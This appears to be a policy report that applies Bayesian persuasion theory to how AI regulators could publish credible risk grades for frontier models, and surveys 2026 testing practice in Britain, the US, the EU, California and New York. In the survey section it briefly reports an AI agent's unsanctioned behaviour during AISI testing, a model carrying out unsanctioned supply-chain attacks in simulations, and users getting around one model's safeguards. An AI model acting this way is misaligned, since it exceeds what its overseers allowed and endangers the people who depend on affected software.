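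The regulator does better if it can prove that the risk is at least 0.4 without revealing anything more. For example, an outside laboratory might confirm that the model had completed a hacking task that no model with a risk below 0.4 can complete. The regulator then can't certify a model at 0.38, even if it wants to. If it certifies every model that qualifies, the certified models' average risk is 0.7 and the developer restricts them all.

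But developers could also suspect that a regulator with stronger evidence would have shown it. They would then ignore the certificate, the regulator would publish exact results for models above 0.7, and the chance would be 0.65. Both outcomes are equilibria. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) mentions a condition from related work on verifiable evidence that, in every state, the sender must do at least as well as it would by revealing that state. Showing red above 0.4 meets this condition. The regulator would like to stop a model at 0.38, but the developer would still release it if the regulator proved that its risk was 0.38.

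*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) treats verifiability as a matter of degree. A sender that has found the probability of the high state to be *s* may choose its message from a set M(s). If M(s) contains only *s*, the sender must report the truth, and if M(s) is the same for every *s*, its findings don't constrain its message. The paper links more verifiability to more commitment power and examines which constraints let the sender do as well as it would with full commitment. In the running example, the strictest constraint, a duty to publish the exact number, gives 0.65, while a certificate that hides the number can give 0.95.

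A small change in the developer's incentives can make commitment unnecessary. If customers' reaction to red lowers the developer's threshold to 0.675, or if the developer bears 52% of the harm, the regulator can draw the line at 0.35, where it wants it. It then has no reason to lie about any model. If the threshold is 0.68 instead, a binding rule achieves 0.99 and cheap talk achieves 0.35. (Even at 0.675, developers could ignore the regulator out of habit, since cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which nobody listens.)

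The last row of the table depends on the regulator not knowing a model's exact risk. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) studies a sender that can commit to a test but not to reporting its result truthfully. Suppose the regulator publicly binds itself to a test that shows only whether the risk is above 0.4. When a model passes, the regulator can't tell whether its risk is 0.38 or 0.05. There is an 87.5% chance that society wants the model released, so the regulator doesn't want to publish red. It reports both results honestly without having promised to. This works only if developers believe that the regulator hasn't secretly run a more precise test.

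### Keeping the rule some of the time

A regulator may usually follow its rules but sometimes give way to pressure. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model this in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, where a head of state commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest. With probability χ, the bank is independent and the report follows the announced method. Otherwise, the head of state chooses what the report says after learning the state of the economy. The firm can't tell which has happened.

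The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, none if that chance is at most 1/4, and a small one (1) in between. A fully independent bank would issue a report that is right three times in four, and the firm would invest 1.5 on average. If χ, the chance that the bank is independent, is only 2/3, the firm no longer trusts good news from that report enough to make the large investment. The leader then does best to commission a report that reveals the true state whenever the bank is independent. Good news leaves the firm exactly 3/4 sure that the economy is good, because the leader also sends good news in a bad economy whenever the bank is not independent. Average investment is 4/3. If χ is below 2/3, the firm won't make the large investment even when the report is fully revealing, and the average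 drops to 1.

The firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 when the bank is fully independent to 1/3 when it is weaker (χ = 2/3), because the leader has to offer more information to be believed. Lipnowski and colleagues call this "productive mistrust". They also prove that, unless commitment has no value to begin with, the sender's payoff can drop suddenly at some prior and some level of credibility, as it does here at 2/3. Such drops rarely happen near full credibility, so a regulator that almost always keeps its rule can expect almost the full benefit.

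The first example in this report, where the regulator wants every model restricted, also has such a threshold. Under the best rule there, the regulator prints red for 3/7 of the safe models. The developer responds the same way whether a lottery or a meddling official produced those false alarms, as long as they cover no more than 3/7 of the safe models. So if officials override the rule less than 3/7 of the time, the regulator can print fewer false alarms of its own and still get 60% of models restricted. If they override it more often, no models get restricted.

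The same approach works for the regulator in the running example, which does care about the true risk. Suppose its staff follow the announced rule with some probability, and otherwise its director picks the colour after seeing the score. If the director publishes red for every model above 0.35, the rule needs a higher cut-off to compensate. When staff follow the rule half the time, the best cut-off is 0.46 and the chance of an acceptable decision is 0.945, only slightly lower than with full commitment. When they follow it less than about 27% of the time, no cut-off works and the chance of an acceptable decision drops to 0.35. If the director instead wants every model graded red, staff must follow the rule at least 82% of the time for any cut-off to work.

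An announced cut-off of exactly 0.4 fails under either director, because any false alarm pulls the average of red models below 0.7. A cut-off of 0.42 still works if the first director interferes no more than about a quarter of the time.

Political pressure may also favour release. Suppose officials replace half of all red grades with green, at random. The remaining red grades still have an average risk of 0.7, so developers obey them, but only 30% of models are restricted instead of 60%. The chance of an acceptable decision is 0.65. Random suppression therefore does damage in proportion to how often it happens, while false alarms can make the signal useless.

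Selective suppression is worse. If officials hide half of the alarms about models above 0.9 and no others, they remove only 5% of all models from the red group. But those models raised the group's average, so without them it falls to about 0.68, and developers then release every model.

The effect of suppressing an alarm also depends on what officials publish instead. If green models always get a green grade and suppressed alarms get no grade, developers can infer from a missing grade that the model was red. In the example of random suppression, they would restrict those models too, and the chance would return to 0.95. If officials had to publish a grade for every model by a fixed date, those who wanted to hide an alarm would have to publish a false green.

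### Counting the red grades

Outsiders can count the regulator's grades even if they can't see how it reached each one. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) ask how much commitment this provides. In their model, the sender can depart from its announced rule without being detected as long as the overall share of each message stays the same. A university that publishes its grade distribution, for example, can't secretly start giving everyone an A. They call a rule credible if the sender can't gain from any undetectable departure.

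Their examples use the same numbers as the red-and-green example, with good cars in place of dangerous models and a buyer in place of the developer. With full commitment, the seller would pass all the good cars and enough bad ones to sell 60% of the cars. But the seller values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one, so it could fail all the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones instead, still passing 60%. The buyer foresees this and buys no cars.

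In the other example, a school wants employers to hire all its students but gains more from placing a good student than a weak one, so it would lose by failing a good student and passing a weak one instead. The full-commitment rule is therefore credible, and publishing the share of students who pass is enough to support it.

Lin and Liu's general condition, cyclical monotonicity, requires that the sender can't gain by reassigning actions among any set of states. It simplifies when states and actions can be ordered. If the receiver chooses between two actions, and neither side's gain from the higher action falls as the state rises, at least one rule that is best under full commitment is also credible. If the two sides' gains move strictly in opposite directions, the sender can't credibly convey any useful information.

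The regulator in the running example is like the school, because it and the developer both have more reason to restrict a riskier model. If the regulator must give red to exactly 60% of models, it can give red to a model with risk 0.38 only by giving green to one with risk above 0.4, and it gains nothing from that swap. A regulator that always wants restriction, whatever the risk, can't gain by swapping grades either, so every rule is credible for it.

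This would be an easy way to bind a regulator if there were thousands of frontier models. A regulator that gives in to temptation publishes red for 65% of models instead of 60%. To tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard deviations), an observer would need nearly 400 grades, which would take more than 30 years at a dozen models a year.

Lin and Liu also consider a finite group with fixed quotas, which solves the detection problem but reduces accuracy somewhat. Suppose the regulator tests twelve models together and must give red to a set number. The riskiest seven have an expected average risk of 0.69, which is too low, while the riskiest six average 0.73. With six red grades, the chance of an acceptable decision is about 0.83. But the quota stays the same however dangerous a particular batch is, so in a year when ten of the twelve models had a risk above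 0.4, four of those ten would get green.

### Reputation

A regulator that expects to grade many models has a reason to keep its word about the current one. Suppose it cares only about how many decisions are acceptable, and developers would permanently stop believing it after one breach. Publishing a false red then gains it one acceptable decision now but loses it 0.6 of an acceptable decision on every later model. It will keep to the rule if it gives each model at least 0.625 times as much weight as the one before.

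That calculation assumes that developers notice every breach. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies a long-lived sender that is credible only because it wants to be believed in future. It finds that a patient sender can match the average payoff it would get with commitment only if receivers can monitor it perfectly and the best rule is partitional, meaning that each state always gets the same message. A rule that signals red above 0.4 is partitional, but one that signals red for 3/7 of safe models, chosen by lottery, is not. After a false alarm under the lottery rule, nobody can tell whether the regulator drew red honestly.

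The requirement of perfect monitoring is hard to meet for AI models. When a developer holds a model back, people may never learn how dangerous it was. Publishing the scores later would expose any breach, but it would also lead developers to release some of the models they had held back.

Less detailed feedback can help. In the published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, making all feedback public often requires punishments that cause losses even when everyone behaves. A record of coarse summary statistics can support any communication the sender prefers to one-off cheap talk, including full Bayesian persuasion, without such losses. A regulator's record might show how many of its last ten red grades complied with the rule, without giving any model's score. Someone developers trust would have to compile it.

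### Extra tests that nobody hears about

Even a regulator that publishes every result of its official test might run more tests in private and publish only the results that suit it. In Dai and colleagues' model, the sender commits to a first test and reveals the result, but can then run additional tests and hide any results it dislikes. It can't forge results, and the receiver doesn't know how many extra tests the sender can run.

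In their main example, the receiver has three options, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. If the receiver is a developer and the sender is a regulator that always prefers more caution, these could be full release of an AI model, limited access and holding the model back. The developer limits access if the chance of danger is at least 1/3 but less than 2/3, and holds the model back if the chance is at least 2/3.

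Suppose the official test leaves the chance of danger at 1/2, so the developer limits access. The regulator now has reason to run a second test that reveals whether the model is dangerous. The regulator publishes the result if the model is dangerous, and the developer holds the model back. It says nothing if the model is safe, hoping that the developer will still limit access. But a developer that expects this will lower its estimate of the danger when no second warning comes, perhaps far enough to release the model.

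Dai and colleagues call a belief "non-credible" if the sender would gain by revealing some state that the receiver still thinks possible. The sender's payoff falls short of what it would get with full commitment in every equilibrium if two conditions hold together:

- The receiver is sufficiently uncertain about how many extra tests the sender can run.
- The best test under full commitment sometimes leaves the receiver with a non-credible belief.

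If the receiver knows how many extra tests the sender can run, the problem disappears, because the sender can run that many uninformative tests and publish all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing. If the receiver is nearly certain of the number, some equilibrium gives the sender nearly its full-commitment payoff. If the best test never produces a non-credible belief, some equilibrium gives the sender its full-commitment payoff however uncertain the receiver is. This last result applies to settings like this one, where the sender always prefers higher actions and the receiver prefers them more in higher states.

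The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example does not face this problem. The judge already convicts after an incriminating result, so the prosecutor can gain nothing more, and after an exonerating result the judge is certain of innocence. A rule that signals red for risks above 0.4 avoids the problem in the same way. Developers already restrict red models, and no extra evidence about a green model can show a risk above 0.4, let alone the 0.7 at which they would restrict it. The problem arises when developers can choose among several degrees of caution, as real developers can.

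*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The sender makes no commitments, not even to a first test. It privately runs one or more tests and shows whichever results it likes. It can still get the payoff it would get with full commitment if the receiver has a "punishing" action that the sender never prefers to the actions it wants the receiver to take.

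A company that can repeat a test and show only a pass can still persuade a customer by using a tougher test. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the customer will adopt it only if at least 3/4 sure that it is good. A single test, reported honestly, could pass every good product and a third of the bad ones. Now suppose the company can always run one test and has an even chance of being able to run each further one. It chooses a test that passes every good product but only a fifth of bad ones, repeats it as often as it can, and shows a pass if it gets one. Over these repeated tries, a third of bad products get a pass, so a customer who sees a pass is 3/4 sure that the product is good, as with the single test.

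The two papers differ partly over what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart allow any belief, even one that contradicts the evidence, while Dai and colleagues require the belief to be consistent with the evidence. This requirement seems more realistic for AI developers, who could hardly go on believing that a model is safe after seeing proof that it is dangerous.

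### What people do in the laboratory

All these results assume that people understand what commitment does for them. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested this assumption with 384 undergraduates at New York University, in 24 sessions of 25 rounds each. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. With no information, a receiver should guess blue.

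The sender first chose a public plan that set how often to send each message for each colour of ball. The sender then saw the ball and could privately revise the plan. The receiver's message came from the original plan with 20%, 80% or 100% probability, depending on the treatment. Senders could lie in half of the treatments and could only tell the truth or send a blank message in the other half.

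Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative senders were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that an ideal Bayesian receiver would make. It is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal the colour. These are the averages for the last ten rounds:

| Chance that the original plan applies | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed | Can only withhold: predicted | Can only withhold: observed |
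|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could only withhold information. Senders also became less informative when they could revise their plans privately. In the treatment where they could lie and the public plan had an 80% chance of applying, average informativeness was 0.43 for public plans and 0.02 for private revisions. Receivers took this into account. When a public plan implied that a "red" message was probably true, receivers were much more likely to guess red if the plan was binding than if it had only a 20% chance of applying.

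But many senders didn't use commitment well. About 30% of the strategies in the 80% treatment with lying, and 33% in the one without, fit what Fréchette and colleagues call "commitment blindness", where the sender's public plan matches what it would have chosen with no commitment. Such senders, when they could lie, planned to say "red" every time, which told receivers nothing. This helps explain why, even with full commitment, senders who couldn't lie were more than twice as informative as those who could, although the theory predicts no difference.

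A testing agency with lawyers and economists would probably understand its own rule better than students playing for $2 did. Still, the gap is a reason to make a regulator's evidence checkable as well as its rule binding. The experiment also favours leaving a margin beyond the theoretical optimum, which makes an ideal receiver exactly indifferent. Given how the receivers actually behaved, the best plan for a sender who could lie was more truthful than that optimum.

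### Devices that could bind a regulator

A **statute** could require the regulator to follow its published rule, but a legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9% of 4,209 clinical trials reported their results to the US Food and Drug Administration within the one-year legal deadline. Those duties fell mostly on companies, and a government agency might be even harder to punish. A law that fixed the regulator's cut-off could also go out of date. If a developer's threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.72, a rule of signalling red above 0.40 would stop working, and the cut-off would have to rise to 0.44. A safer law would fix the procedure and let the regulator revise the cut-off between rounds of testing, but never during one.

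With **pre-registered thresholds**, the regulator publishes its list of tests and the cut-off for each before it receives the model. This prevents it from choosing a threshold to fit the result, and requires few resources. To also deal with extra tests, the list would have to cover every test the regulator can run. If the regulator had a fixed number of test slots and published an entry for each, including the empty ones, this would come close to the case in which Dai and colleagues' problem disappears.

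An **outside audit** can check individual grades without revealing scores to developers. The auditor sees the scores in confidence and reports only whether each grade it checks followed the rule. It doesn't need to check every grade. Suppose a regulator caught breaking the rule would lose its influence over the next dozen models. It would then lose about seven acceptable decisions to gain one, so auditing one red grade in seven at random would be enough to deter it. The auditor must be independent of both the regulator and the developers.

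A regulator might also have an outside assessor make the announcement. In *Indirect Persuasion*, Deb, Pai and Said study a principal that wants to influence a receiver but can't commit to filtering what its better-informed agent says, because the agent's messages are public. They show that the principal can do as well as it would with the best filter by committing to an employment contract with the agent. By analogy, a regulator could pay the assessor under a contract that makes it worthwhile to publish red only above 0.4. The regulator would then have to keep a contract, which a court can enforce, rather than a promise about what it will say.

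**Automatic publication** goes furthest, because the testing system posts the grade at a set time without anyone's approval. This stops officials from upgrading a 0.38 to red or withholding an alarm, provided that they can't quietly rerun the test until they like the result. Some manual override is probably unavoidable, since tests can malfunction and a grade might reveal a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it. If the regulator logs every override publicly, developers can at least see how often the rule applies.

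## Whether governments now publish committed signals

Britain, the United States, the EU, California and New York all have a public body or a law that deals with the risks of frontier models. As of December 2026, none of them publishes test results under a rule announced in advance. To give developers a signal they could rely on when deciding whether to launch a model, a regulator would need a published rule, automatic publication of results, guaranteed access to new models, independence from anyone who wants a particular result, and findings that come out before the decision is made.

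| | Britain | United States | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule for turning test results into a signal | No | No, the threshold is classified | No, only a threshold for computing power | No |
| Automatic publication | No | No, public reports have stopped | Only a list of models | Developers publish their own reports |
| Guaranteed access to models | No | No | Yes | No |
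| Independent testing body | No, part of a government department | No, increasingly close to the White House | No, part of the European Commission | No state testing body |
| Official findings public before release | Not for the recent Astra models | No | Not required | No |

### British findings come after launch

The AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to sending a public signal because it often publishes results for named models. It found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It has also published an incident report about an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during AISI's own testing.

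These reports are informative, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) has announced no scale for grading models. Its stated mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks", so developers are not its main audience. The nearest thing to a grade comes from OpenAI, which rates its Astra models "critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework. AISI reported in December that its results supported that rating. An outside check on a company's scale is useful, but the company still sets the thresholds and can change them.

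The findings also come late. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and that AISI tested it that same week. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A finding published after a launch can't affect that launch, though it can still lead the developer to tighten safeguards or be more careful with its next model.

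Developers may hear from the regulator privately before it publishes a signal. The UK government (2025) said that AISI was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems were in wide use. This help conflicts with a coarse public grade, because a developer needs the details to fix a flaw and no longer depends on the grade once it has them. In the running example, the chance of an acceptable decision then falls from 0.95 to 0.65, as under full disclosure.

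But fixing flaws also lowers the risk. Suppose detailed feedback lets the developer halve the risk of every model at no cost. It then releases them all, since none has a risk above 0.5, and only 70% of those decisions are acceptable. Society's average payoff is still higher, at 0.20 compared with 0.12 under the best signal without fixes. Feedback beats the signal on this measure if it cuts risks by more than 42%. A regulator should be sparing with details if it can only measure risk, but probably not if it can also help reduce it.

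### When a developer can decline the test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the UK government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. These commitments do not amount to a promise to submit every model. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones. Anthropic was offering the model only to a set of US organisations at the time.

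Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies", according to a Politico story cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models.

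According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. By November AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The interruption was short, but it showed that AISI's access depends on the companies and on a foreign government.

A developer may have reason to decline a test even if it knows nothing special about its model. In the running example, the developer's payoff under the best rule is 0.20, the same as with no test, so any burden from testing, such as staff time or a week's delay, is enough to make it decline.

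If testing costs the developer 0.01, the regulator can make up for this only by being more lenient. A cut-off of about 0.44 makes the signal worth just enough for the developer to submit its model, but lowers the chance of an acceptable decision from 0.95 to about 0.91. Full disclosure gives the developer 0.245, the most any signal can, so the developer will decline testing under any rule if it costs more than 0.045.

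A strong public reaction to red grades makes this problem worse. In the earlier example where customers penalise the release of a red model, the regulator can set the cutoff at 0.35 and get every decision right. But the developer then expects a payoff of only 0.184, so it would rather skip the test and get 0.20. It would take part only if customers also penalised the release of untested models, by a little over 0.016.

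If developers decline tests for half of their models, regardless of risk, the chance of an acceptable decision across all models is 0.65, no better than if the regulator published the exact risk of every model. This is a reason to make testing compulsory, even where developers keep the final say over release. The regulator could then choose its cut-off without having to make the test attractive to developers.

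### American reviews come earlier but stay secret

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a review early enough to affect a launch. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access. The order imposes no licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government had cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and would look only at models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities.

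A classified threshold determines which models count. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch errors. The NSA director also decides when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). A developer might therefore hand over its model without knowing the threshold, and then not learn the result.

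The rest of the framework, which the White House finalised in August, is also not public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, despite an agreement the two had reached in September.

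Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But the government could keep its hacking tests classified and announce only whether a model passed, provided that developers knew roughly how much risk a failure implied.

The US used to publish more than this, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, released some of its evaluations. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, and Senator Budd cited it when he wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

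In November the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In August, members of Congress had started asking why. Even the earlier reports gave American developers little guidance, since the two evaluations that Budd's letter cites, from September 2025 and May 2026, both covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

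CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The reason given was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

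Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months in the job. More money would let the centre run better tests, but it wouldn't give developers a reason to trust results that the White House could change.

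The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, test AI models as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on AI developers for funding, and many already have secure facilities and relevant contracts. Government agencies would still decide what to do about each model. Developers would get no signal unless somebody also published the test results.

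### What the law makes public in Europe, California and New York

The EU has the strongest right of access. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds, and it obliges officials to protect trade secrets.

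One part of the Act does resemble a signal rule, because it is public and has a clear cut-off. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission has to publish a list of the models in this category. However, a developer already knows how much computing power it used, so seeing its model on the list doesn't change its belief about the risk. The Commission can also add models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their capabilities or number of users. Such a decision might tell a developer something new, but it depends on the Commission's judgement rather than a fixed cut-off.

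The EU's voluntary code of practice adds little public information. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the time they launch the model. They must publish a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more publication, but by developers rather than the regulator. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, by the time it launches a new frontier model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also say how far outside evaluators took part, and it may redact some material. Such reports can inform customers, investors and rivals, but they can't give the developer new information about its own model, as a regulator's signal is supposed to do.

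Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Summaries without names can't guide the decision on a particular model, but they could change developers' prior beliefs about how often things go wrong, and therefore which signal rule works best.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will issue annual reports. If those reports assessed named companies, they could become a kind of public grade, but most launches would happen between reports.

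### Has a government finding changed a release?

The clearest case of a government changing a release is the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, issued three days after their launch. The Commerce Department acted after Amazon warned that users could get around Fable's safeguards, according to CIO Dive. The finding behind the order did not come from a published government test.

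Two weeks after the order, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide a few days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained new classifiers, programs that detect and block misuse. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said they would stop the techniques in Amazon's report 99.9% of the time but would also flag more harmless coding requests.

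The government had its own test results. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, publishing CAISI's view of the old safeguards might have weakened the case for the ban. But the public knows what CAISI found only from Anthropic's account, and other developers can't tell from the episode how weak a safeguard has to be before the government intervenes.

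A public warning alone might not have worked on Anthropic, which had seen the evidence and thought the flaw was minor. Global Government Forum reports that the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". In effect, it was asking for a published rule for bans rather than for signals.

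Governments also influence releases through talks with developers. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, it said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access. Neither Anthropic nor the government published a test result that explained the limit.

There is no public evidence that a signal from AISI led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, the same day that AISI published its finding about supply-chain attacks, but that finding concerned the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the new model had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. AISI may have shared its concerns with OpenAI in private, but there is no public evidence of that either.

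## What developers already know

The theory so far assumes that a developer knows no more than the regulator, but real developers have private information. If a developer knows better than the regulator what it stands to gain or lose from a release, the regulator can't be sure which decision a grade will lead to. If the developer knows more about how dangerous the model is, the same grade means something different to it than to everyone else.

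### A threshold that only the developer knows

Suppose the developer in the running example restricts its model when the posterior mean of the risk reaches a threshold of either 0.6 or 0.8. Both thresholds are equally likely, and only the developer knows which one applies. For example, the threshold could be 0.6 if the developer bears 58% of the harm and 0.8 if it bears 44%, and its share could depend on contracts and insurance that the regulator can't see. It is still best for society to restrict every model with a risk above 0.35.

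A regulator that planned for the average threshold, 0.7, would keep publishing red for models with risk above 0.4. Red models would then have an average risk of 0.7, so a developer with a threshold of 0.6 would restrict them, but a developer with a threshold of 0.8 would release everything. The chance of an acceptable decision would be 0.95 with the first developer and 0.35 with the second, or 0.65 on average. If the regulator raised the line to 0.6, red models would have an average risk of 0.8 and either developer would restrict them. The chance of an acceptable decision would then be 0.75, the most that any rule with two values can achieve.

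Adding a third band does not help if the bands stay in order of risk. With lines at 0.45 and 0.75, amber models have an average risk of 0.6, so only the more cautious developer restricts them. Red models average 0.875, so both developers restrict them. The chance of an acceptable decision is again 0.75, the sum of 0.35 from safe releases, 0.25 from red models and 0.15 (half of 0.30) from amber models. Moving the lines changes the split between amber and red but never raises the total.

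But the red band in that scheme has risk to spare, because its average of 0.875 is more than the 0.8 it needs. The regulator can use the surplus by moving some less risky models into red. If it took them from the top of amber, amber's average would fall below 0.6. So it takes them from the top of green instead:

| Grade | True risk | Share of models | Average risk | Who restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
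| Green | Below 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.2 | Neither |
| Amber | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.6 | Only a developer with threshold 0.6 |
| Red | 0.4 to 0.45, and above 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.8 | Both |

The average for red is (0.05 × 0.425 + 0.25 × 0.875) ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. The chance of an acceptable decision rises to 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.80.

No rule does better, as the price check from the discussion of bi-pooling confirms. Let the price of a risk level *r* be 2.5 × (r − 0.4) when *r* is above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. This convex curve reaches 0.5 at a mean of 0.6, where half of developers restrict, and 1 at a mean of 0.8, where all do. The average price across all models is 0.45, so no rule can get more than 45% of models restricted on average. Acceptable releases add at most 0.35.

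### Why the odd rule would be hard to defend

Under this rule, a model with a risk of 0.42 gets red and a model with a risk of 0.74 gets amber. As with other rules that grade risks out of order, a developer can sometimes improve its grade by making its model more dangerous. Real ratings rarely work this way. *A Delegation Approach to Persuasion* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) gives credit ratings, restaurant hygiene certificates and letter grades for exams as examples of schemes that follow the order of the underlying scores and don't assign grades at random.

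A lottery could replace the out-of-order band. The regulator would publish red for a random five in six of the models with a risk above 0.7 and one in six of those between 0.4 and 0.7, and amber for the rest of both groups. The average risk would again be 0.8 for red and 0.6 for amber, but the regulator would have to explain why it used a lottery to decide whether a model with a risk of 0.95 should be graded amber.

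The odd rule also looks worse by society's average payoff:

| Rule | Chance of an acceptable decision | Society's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exact risk published | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Red above 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Amber from 0.45 to 0.75, red from 0.4 to 0.45 and above 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.045 |
| Amber from 0.55 to 0.65, red from 0.52 to 0.55 and above 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| A separate rule for each threshold, if the regulator knew it | 0.875 | 0.09 |

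The rule that makes acceptable decisions most likely has a lower average payoff than plain red above 0.6, because a developer with a threshold of 0.8 releases every amber model, including some with risks above 0.7. A milder version of it beats plain red above 0.6 on both measures, but its average payoff is only about 0.01 higher. That seems a small gain for a scale that would be very hard to explain to the public.

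The advantage also depends on having two well-separated thresholds. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, hardly any developer restricts an amber model with an average risk of exactly 0.6, so the odd rule's chance of an acceptable decision falls to 0.65. The rule of signalling red above 0.6 still gives a chance of 0.75, which no other rule can now beat.

That is an instance of a general result in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016), a longer draft of a paper published the following year. If the density of private thresholds is log-concave, the best signal reveals the exact state below some cutoff and pools everything above it, whatever the prior. Uniform and normal distributions have this property, but a distribution with two separate peaks does not. In the example, revealing exact risks below 0.6 would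 change nothing, because no developer restricts at those levels, so a green signal is enough. The cutoff rises as receivers become more reluctant to act.

A regulator may not even know the odds of each threshold. *Regret* is the gap between what the regulator achieves and what it could have achieved had it known the receiver's payoffs, and *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) studies how to keep this gap small for every possible receiver. With red above 0.6, the regulator's regret is 0.25 if the threshold turns out to be 0.6, because a rule made for that developer would have got every decision right. The odd rule cuts the largest possible regret to 0.10, so it has some appeal even for a regulator that doesn't know these odds.

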